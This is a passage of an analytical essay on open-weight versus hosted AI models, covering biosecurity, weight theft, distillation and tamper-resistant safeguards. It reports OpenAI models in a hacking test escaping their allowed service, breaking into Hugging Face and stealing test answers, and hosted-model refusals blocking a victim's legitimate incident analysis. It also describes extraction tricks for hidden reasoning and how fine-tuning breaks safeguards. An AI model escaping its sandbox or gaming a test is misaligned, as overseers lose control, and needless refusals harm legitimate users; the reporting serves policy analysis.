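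Amodei agreed with the signers that open weights widen access, increase competition in some uses and give customers more control. He also agreed that targeted legal and commercial measures should deal with distillation. But he disagreed that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely.

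His main example was biology. A sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials. Defending against it would take years even in the best case, he wrote, citing Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that sped up Covid-19 vaccines. Giving everyone the same model would not make defenders equal to attackers, because defenders would still have to test, manufacture and distribute a vaccine.

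Computer security has the same problem on a shorter timescale. In Epoch AI's Firefox test, the defenders had already found and fixed the flaws, and the danger came from the delay before users received the update. Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* contrasts this with critic Papadatos's point that hospitals cannot change tactics within a week, as ransomware gangs can.

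Whether attackers or defenders gain more probably varies by threat. Broad access helps defenders most when they can act within hours on what a model finds, as a well-staffed security team can. Amodei's biology example is the opposite case, although it assumes that models can give an amateur decisive help. He wants testing before release to settle such questions. Tests can show what a model enables an attacker to do, but they reveal less about how fast hospitals, software companies and governments will respond.

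### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, an incident gave defenders of open weights two new arguments. Hugging Face runs the best-known website for sharing open models and datasets. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous AI system had used a malicious dataset to break into the company's servers, had stolen credentials, and had spread through several internal clusters over a weekend.

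Hugging Face wanted to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. It first tried leading hosted models, but the providers' safeguards blocked its requests because they contained real attack commands. The company then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company.

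Hugging Face did not yet know who was responsible. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that the attackers were its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. OpenAI had been testing how well they could hack, with their refusals reduced and without the classifiers it uses in its products. The models were supposed to reach only an internal service for installing software. They found a previously unknown flaw in it, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test.

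Critics cite the accidental attack by OpenAI's models to argue that keeping weights private does not prevent harm. The timing supports them. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the attack on 16 July but realised only on 20 July that its own models had carried it out. OpenAI had the weights and controlled the test, yet for days its monitoring did not link the attack to its models.

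The incident is evidence that a developer won't necessarily monitor a model well just because it controls the model. But nobody outside OpenAI had misused the models, and the company had deliberately turned off many of the safeguards it applies to customers, so the incident is weak evidence about how well hosts catch dangerous users. Private weights also had an advantage here, because OpenAI could deactivate and encrypt the unreleased model afterwards. If the weights had been public, other people could have kept running it.

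The refusals are a more direct problem for Anthropic's argument. A safeguard that cannot distinguish a victim from an attacker hinders the victim but not an attacker who uses an open model. Willison called the incident the strongest case yet that unequal access to models is making software harder to secure. Hugging Face advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines, but said the incident was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

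Hosts can reduce this problem by verifying who defenders are and loosening the safeguards for them. OpenAI added Hugging Face to such a programme after the attack. But this approval only helps in an emergency if it is already in place, and the victim must still be willing to send its data to another company. A defender can run an open model without getting approval or sending its data to anyone else.

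### Privacy and dependence on a supplier

Some organisations cannot send their data to an AI company. Mishcon de Reya, a law firm that examined Anthropic's proposals, listed sensitive data analysis, regulated work and authorised security testing among the legitimate uses of open models. The provider of a hosted model can promise not to keep customers' conversations, but Anthropic's chikungunya case showed that not keeping them also removes evidence of misuse.

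Customers of a hosted model can also lose it overnight. In June 2026, the US government used an export-control order to make Anthropic suspend foreign nationals' access to its newest models. Anthropic took down Fable 5, according to Cremieux's *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*. The security researcher Niels Provos used this as a warning in an essay that month, which Noqta summarised. He argued that nobody can revoke a downloaded model by political order, and that its users can keep the same version indefinitely.

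Anthropic counts the ability to withdraw a model as a safety feature, but the June order shows that a government can use that ability against customers who have done nothing wrong. Amodei's reply covers only part of this objection. He accepts that open weights give customers more control, and he wants harmless open models to remain available. That would satisfy a hospital that needs a modest model for its records, but a foreign company that needs a leading model would still depend on an American supplier and on the US government.

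Both objections show that oversight by the developer has drawbacks, which people outside the United States may find especially serious. They don't disprove the claim that releasing weights ends that oversight.

### Commercial interest

Anthropic earns money from hosted models, so it would benefit if the law kept strong free competitors off the market. Noqta reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing". Amodei denies wanting protection from competition, but mandatory testing could favour Anthropic because a large company can afford it more easily. Exempting less capable models would reduce the burden on small developers.

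The signers of the July letter have commercial interests too. Nvidia sells chips to people who run models themselves, and Microsoft, Amazon and Google rent computers to them. The start-ups that signed would pay more if they had to rely on a few closed suppliers. Fortune (2026) questioned whether the leading companies' support for keeping Chinese models available was genuine.

These interests are a reason to check each side's claims, but they do not make those claims false. The signers accept that a release is irreversible, although many of them would profit from denying it. AISI, CAISI and Epoch AI measured the capability gap with their own tests, so estimates of its size do not rely on Anthropic's claims.

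Anthropic's motives matter more where outsiders have to trust its claims. The company has not published enough to show how much misuse it misses, and Amodei's estimate of how much models help amateurs in biology comes from Anthropic's own tests. Independent testers could check both without judging whether Anthropic is sincere.

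## Preventing theft of weights and building safeguards into them

A developer that hosts its model can oversee how it is used only while nobody else has the weights. Someone who steals the weights escapes that oversight as completely as someone who downloads an open-weight model. In a June proposal to governments, Anthropic (2026) argued that good safeguards on a hosted model are not enough if somebody can steal the model or covertly copy it.

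Releasing a model's weights makes it available to everyone at once, whereas a government that stole Claude's weights would probably keep them for its own hackers and soldiers. Amodei's lone attacker would gain nothing from the theft unless someone leaked or sold the files. But the theft would raise his primary concern, that an authoritarian state gains powerful AI.

### Anthropic's security standard

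In its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic commits not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. When a model reaches a "Capability Threshold", the company must upgrade its protections. AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) includes deployment standards against misuse by customers and separate security standards against theft. Anthropic activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 as a precaution, before it had established that the model needed it.

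The security standard requires Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". "Most" leaves out some important ones:

- **In scope:** political hackers, criminal and terrorist groups, corporate spies, ordinary employees, and state hacking programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques.
- **Out of scope:** states that target Anthropic specifically with new methods of attack, a handful of other groups with comparable resources, and "sophisticated insiders", whom the policy defines by their access to systems that process the weights.

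Anthropic added the exception for sophisticated insiders in version 2.2 of the policy, days before it activated the standard.

The Future of Life Institute (2025) lists measures the standard requires, including access controls around sensitive assets, continuous monitoring, audits, and documented compliance when a partner hosts the model. In its May 2025 announcement, Anthropic said it had put more than 100 security controls in place. For example, two people must approve access to the weights, and company computers run only approved software.

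Crouse (2025) reported in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* that Anthropic also restricted outbound network traffic. This control relies on the large size of the weight files. If a model's weights take up one terabyte and a thief can send out only one megabyte a second without setting off an alarm, copying them would take more than 11 days, which gives the security team time to notice. The same limit would hardly slow the theft of a password or a customer list because they are so small.

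In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3, which dropped its promise to pause unilaterally if it could not put the required safeguards in place. The new version also separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. One reason Anthropic gave was a conclusion by the research organisation RAND that nobody could yet secure weights against the top-priority operations of the most capable states, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic therefore does not promise to keep its weights from the governments that worry Amodei most.

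The public would not necessarily hear of a theft. In December 2025, Anthropic published a framework for complying with SB 53, a California law. Anthropic says the framework covers how it protects weights and responds to safety incidents. Under the law, theft of weights is a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or injury. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal would drop that condition and require developers to tell the government within 15 days of discovering any unauthorised removal of a covered model's weights. It would also require regular penetration tests, in which hired hackers try to break in.

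### Who counts as an insider

While version 2.2 was in force, a critic argued publicly that Anthropic was probably breaking its own security standard. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run Claude in their data centres, and the critic thought that senior people there could obtain the weights. He argued that a mildly sophisticated team with unlimited access to the hardware could read the weights unencrypted while a machine was processing them. Google and Microsoft also compete with Anthropic, and the standard covers corporate espionage.

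The argument depends on how Anthropic classifies these people. If they are outsiders, the standard requires protection against them, and the critic doubted that Anthropic had that protection. If they are sophisticated insiders, Anthropic is complying, but the exception is much larger than it looks. The critic estimated that it would cover 2,000 to 3,000 people, while readers he had asked expected 50 to 100.

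An Anthropic employee replied that he associated sophisticated insiders with authorised access to the weights, which he did not think thousands of people at partner companies had. He said partner staff who could touch the machines but lacked this authorisation were in scope, and he believed Anthropic was well protected against them. However, he said the judgement was not his to make, and he did not know every detail of how the company had vetted its partners' controls. He could not explain why the policy referred to access to "systems that process model weights" rather than to the weights. He was mainly worried about terrorists acting alone or in small groups at this level of capability, so he thought it was enough to stop most opportunistic attackers.

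Another participant pointed out that being near a server does not by itself let someone read its contents. Amazon designed its Nitro hardware so that no employee, however senior, can read customers' data, and the security firm NCC Group found no gaps in that claim. The critic answered that attackers with physical access have a long record of defeating such protections, and that Anthropic had itself published a paper on what data centres would need to withstand such attackers.

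Nobody settled the dispute. The critic called his view of the partners' security a best guess, but he did show that the policy was unclear about which attackers it covered. An outside auditor with access to the partners' controls could answer the remaining questions about their security. Without one, the public has to rely on Anthropic's own account of how well it guards the weights.

### Copying abilities without the weights

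A competitor can acquire some of a model's abilities without breaking into its developer's systems. In distillation, a competitor sends a strong "teacher" model many prompts, collects its answers and trains a weaker "student" model to imitate them. The student has different weights and usually remains worse than the teacher, but training it this way can take much less money and computing power than reaching the same level without the teacher's answers.

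AI companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, told Bloomberg that Anthropic does this too, according to *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* (林, 2026). Anthropic objects to large, covert distillation campaigns by companies that have no permission to use Claude. It does not sell access to Claude in China, so Chinese laboratories reach it through resellers that run thousands of accounts under false identities, often with stolen cards or API keys.

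The reasoning Claude writes before it answers is the most valuable thing to copy, because a model learns more from worked solutions than from answers alone. Anthropic therefore shows customers a summary of it. Its API also returns a "thinking signature", a reference that lets the system find the full reasoning later in the conversation. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these signatures, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into the original text. Another laboratory tried more than 12,000 requests, each with a different trick for extracting the reasoning, and built a larger campaign on the few that worked.

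### Anthropic's accusations in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of them. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

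In a letter to US senators dated 10 June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of a larger campaign, with about 25,000 accounts and 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to ChinaTechNews' *Alibaba Faces Allegations of Stealing AI Capabilities from Anthropic* (2026). The distillation part of the September 2026 threat report then named seven Chinese laboratories. Anthropic gave totals for five of them:

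| Laboratory | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Fraudulent accounts mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | nearly 5,000 in the first of two main pools |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day operation |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | no figure |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day operation |
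| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | more than 1,500 |

These come to about 190 million exchanges. The June and September figures for Alibaba overlap, so adding them would count some traffic twice. Of the other two laboratories, SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude, and MiniMax set up a reselling service through a shell company, apparently to collect such records itself.

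Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly passed their own customers' requests to Claude and presented its answers as their own. Some of those requests contained secrets. One engineer at a large Chinese state company, who thought he was using Moonshot's Kimi, revealed internal code and working passwords from several firms.

### How the accused responded

The public argument began over Moonshot's Kimi K3, before the September report. In July, the White House official Michael Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5 on a large scale (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's enterprise business, had already denied that K3 was a distilled copy and credited original changes to its architecture (李, 2026, *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议*). Dean Ball of OpenAI, who attacked K3 on other grounds, accepted that distillation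 could not account for its performance.

Randy Xia, a Moonshot employee, joked that the company must have set a world record, since Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July (华尔街见闻, *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*). The timing is a fair objection to the claim that Fable was K3's main source, though Anthropic had also offered Fable 5 earlier, until a US government order in June led it to take the model down. The objection does not apply to the September accusation, which concerns Claude's Opus models and traffic going back to May.

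According to Shen's *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (2026), independent researchers also complained in July that the accusers had shown too little evidence. China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations baseless and a double standard, and claimed that many American companies had distilled Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States*, 2026).

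After the September report, Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg, and DeepSeek did not reply to a question sent outside office hours. Alibaba had not answered a request about the June letter when the state-owned *Global Times* published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). Citing The Information, Stan (2026) reported in *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* that China's internet regulator had summoned all seven companies and begun investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot. The regulator is interested in whether Chinese users' data reached Anthropic. Its inquiry suggests it takes that allegation seriously, but it is not a finding that either company trained on Claude's answers.

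Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and holds the logs itself. It says it traced the February campaigns through internet addresses, payment patterns and request data that matched individual staff, and that other companies had seen some of the same activity. If this account is accurate, it is good evidence of who sent the requests. It is much harder for Anthropic to establish how much the answers improved any particular Chinese model.

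### What distillation means for hosting

Hosting a model keeps its weights private, but each answer reveals a little of what the model can do. Anthropic has to allow for this in its argument, because a rival can use millions of harmless-looking exchanges to train its own model to reason better, even if the host refuses to help someone make a weapon.

Anthropic reports from its own research that a student model trained on copied exchanges with Claude can gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when those exchanges contain little about either subject, because general reasoning helps with both. The student does not inherit Claude's safeguards. If the student's developer then publishes its weights, anyone can use those abilities without oversight, even though Anthropic never released Claude's weights.

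Distillation leaves the host more room to respond than theft does, because the copier has to keep querying the model. At Alibaba's peak, its accounts averaged more than 800 exchanges each per day, which looks unlike ordinary use. Anthropic has built classifiers for such patterns and demands proof of identity from suspicious accounts. With Fable 5.1, it also stopped new API accounts from editing the text that precedes Claude's reasoning, a common way of making Claude reveal that reasoning. Zhipu gave up trying to copy Fable's hacking skills because the safeguards spoiled the results. It switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, whose safeguards its staff considered weaker.

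Yet the reported volume rose more than tenfold between February and September. Better detection may explain part of that, but Anthropic's defences did not stop the campaigns. When it banned Alibaba's first pool of accounts, the traffic moved to a second. If Amodei is right that distillation narrows but does not close the gap between Chinese and American models, hosting a model delays the spread of its abilities, and for how long depends partly on how well the host detects copying.

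### Making refusals survive fine-tuning

If a developer cannot oversee how a model is used after release, it has to build the protection into the weights. In 2024, Anthropic's condition for releasing a dangerous model was that its safety training survive hostile fine-tuning. This is difficult to achieve because refusal training mostly changes how a model behaves and leaves its knowledge in place, so an attacker only has to get the model to reveal what it already knows.

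Tamirisa and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to prepare a model for such attacks by simulating them during training. They repeatedly fine-tuned the model as an attacker would, then adjusted the original weights to make the attack less effective. They reported that the safeguards survived hundreds of fine-tuning steps, each a small update to the weights. But an attacker with the weights can keep trying new fine-tuning settings for years, and Qi and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, retested this method and a similar one and found that modest changes to the attacker's fine-tuning could break them.

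### Removing dangerous knowledge

A developer can instead try to prevent the model from learning the dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this for biological weapons in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They searched the training data for suspicious terms, ran a classifier on the matching documents, and removed those it flagged as dangerous. They then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on the filtered and unfiltered data, and compared the models' knowledge of topics related to biological threats.

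The filtered models knew much less about those topics and showed no loss of unrelated abilities. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of text about biological threats. This was more than ten times as much fine-tuning as earlier safeguards, added after training, had withstood. An attacker had to teach the models the subject because fine-tuning could not just uncover hidden knowledge.

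The protection failed when the researchers supplied the missing information in the prompt. A filtered model can still read a paper and reason about it, so a user who gives it a search tool or the right documents gets some of the help back. The filter works best against novices who don't know what to look for. A state laboratory already has the documents and could fine-tune the model for longer than the researchers did. The test models were also small. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, about 400 times as many, and a model that large may infer more from the information the filter leaves in.

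In his July 2026 post, Amodei also mentioned research on "modular training strategies" by Anthropic and AE Studio, an American software company that also works on AI safety. Such methods generally aim to confine one kind of knowledge to a separate part of the network, which the developer can remove before release. Amodei called them promising but gave no results.

Shilov and colleagues (2025) tested one version of this idea in *Beyond Data Filtering*, a paper from Anthropic's fellowship programme. They reserved some of a model's weights for a chosen subject and let text labelled with that subject update only those weights. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero. The method is meant to tolerate labelling mistakes, which matter because a filter may miss some dangerous documents among billions.

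In the main realistic test, researchers trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology. With imperfect labels, the method removed more biology than filtering did for a given loss of other knowledge. Restoring the biology by fine-tuning took seven times as many steps as it did after RMU, a method that suppresses knowledge after training. But RMU is easy to undo, so seven times as many steps is still not many. The model was also far too small to help anyone make a weapon, and removing knowledge from the weights doesn't stop a model from using documents that a user puts in the prompt.

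Modular training could be more practical than filtering because a developer would need to train only one model instead of two. The developer could keep the complete version on its own servers for approved biologists and publish a version without the dangerous part. Thieves who broke into the servers would still get the complete version.

### Skills that are also useful

Both methods work best on narrow knowledge that few legitimate users need, such as how to make a known pathogen more dangerous. But much misuse draws on ordinary skills. Finding a flaw in a browser is the first step in both fixing and exploiting it, so removing that skill would make the model less useful to security teams. Developers would find it even harder to give up a model's ability to write persuasive emails or build databases, though fraudsters and surveillance agencies use these skills too.

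Biology has the same problem once the work goes beyond known weapons. One researcher in the September 2026 report used Claude to build an atlas of venom toxins and a system for designing new ones. The stated aim was to find painkillers and antidepressants, but the atlas also covered molecules that paralyse. Anthropic had built its biological classifier to keep novices from making known weapons, so by design it let most of this work through. Anthropic concluded that no classifier can reliably tell what such a user intends.

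Developers have even less information about users when they filter training data, because they do it before the model has any users. Filtering out toxin design would deny it to people developing painkillers, while leaving it in would make it available to everyone who downloads the model.
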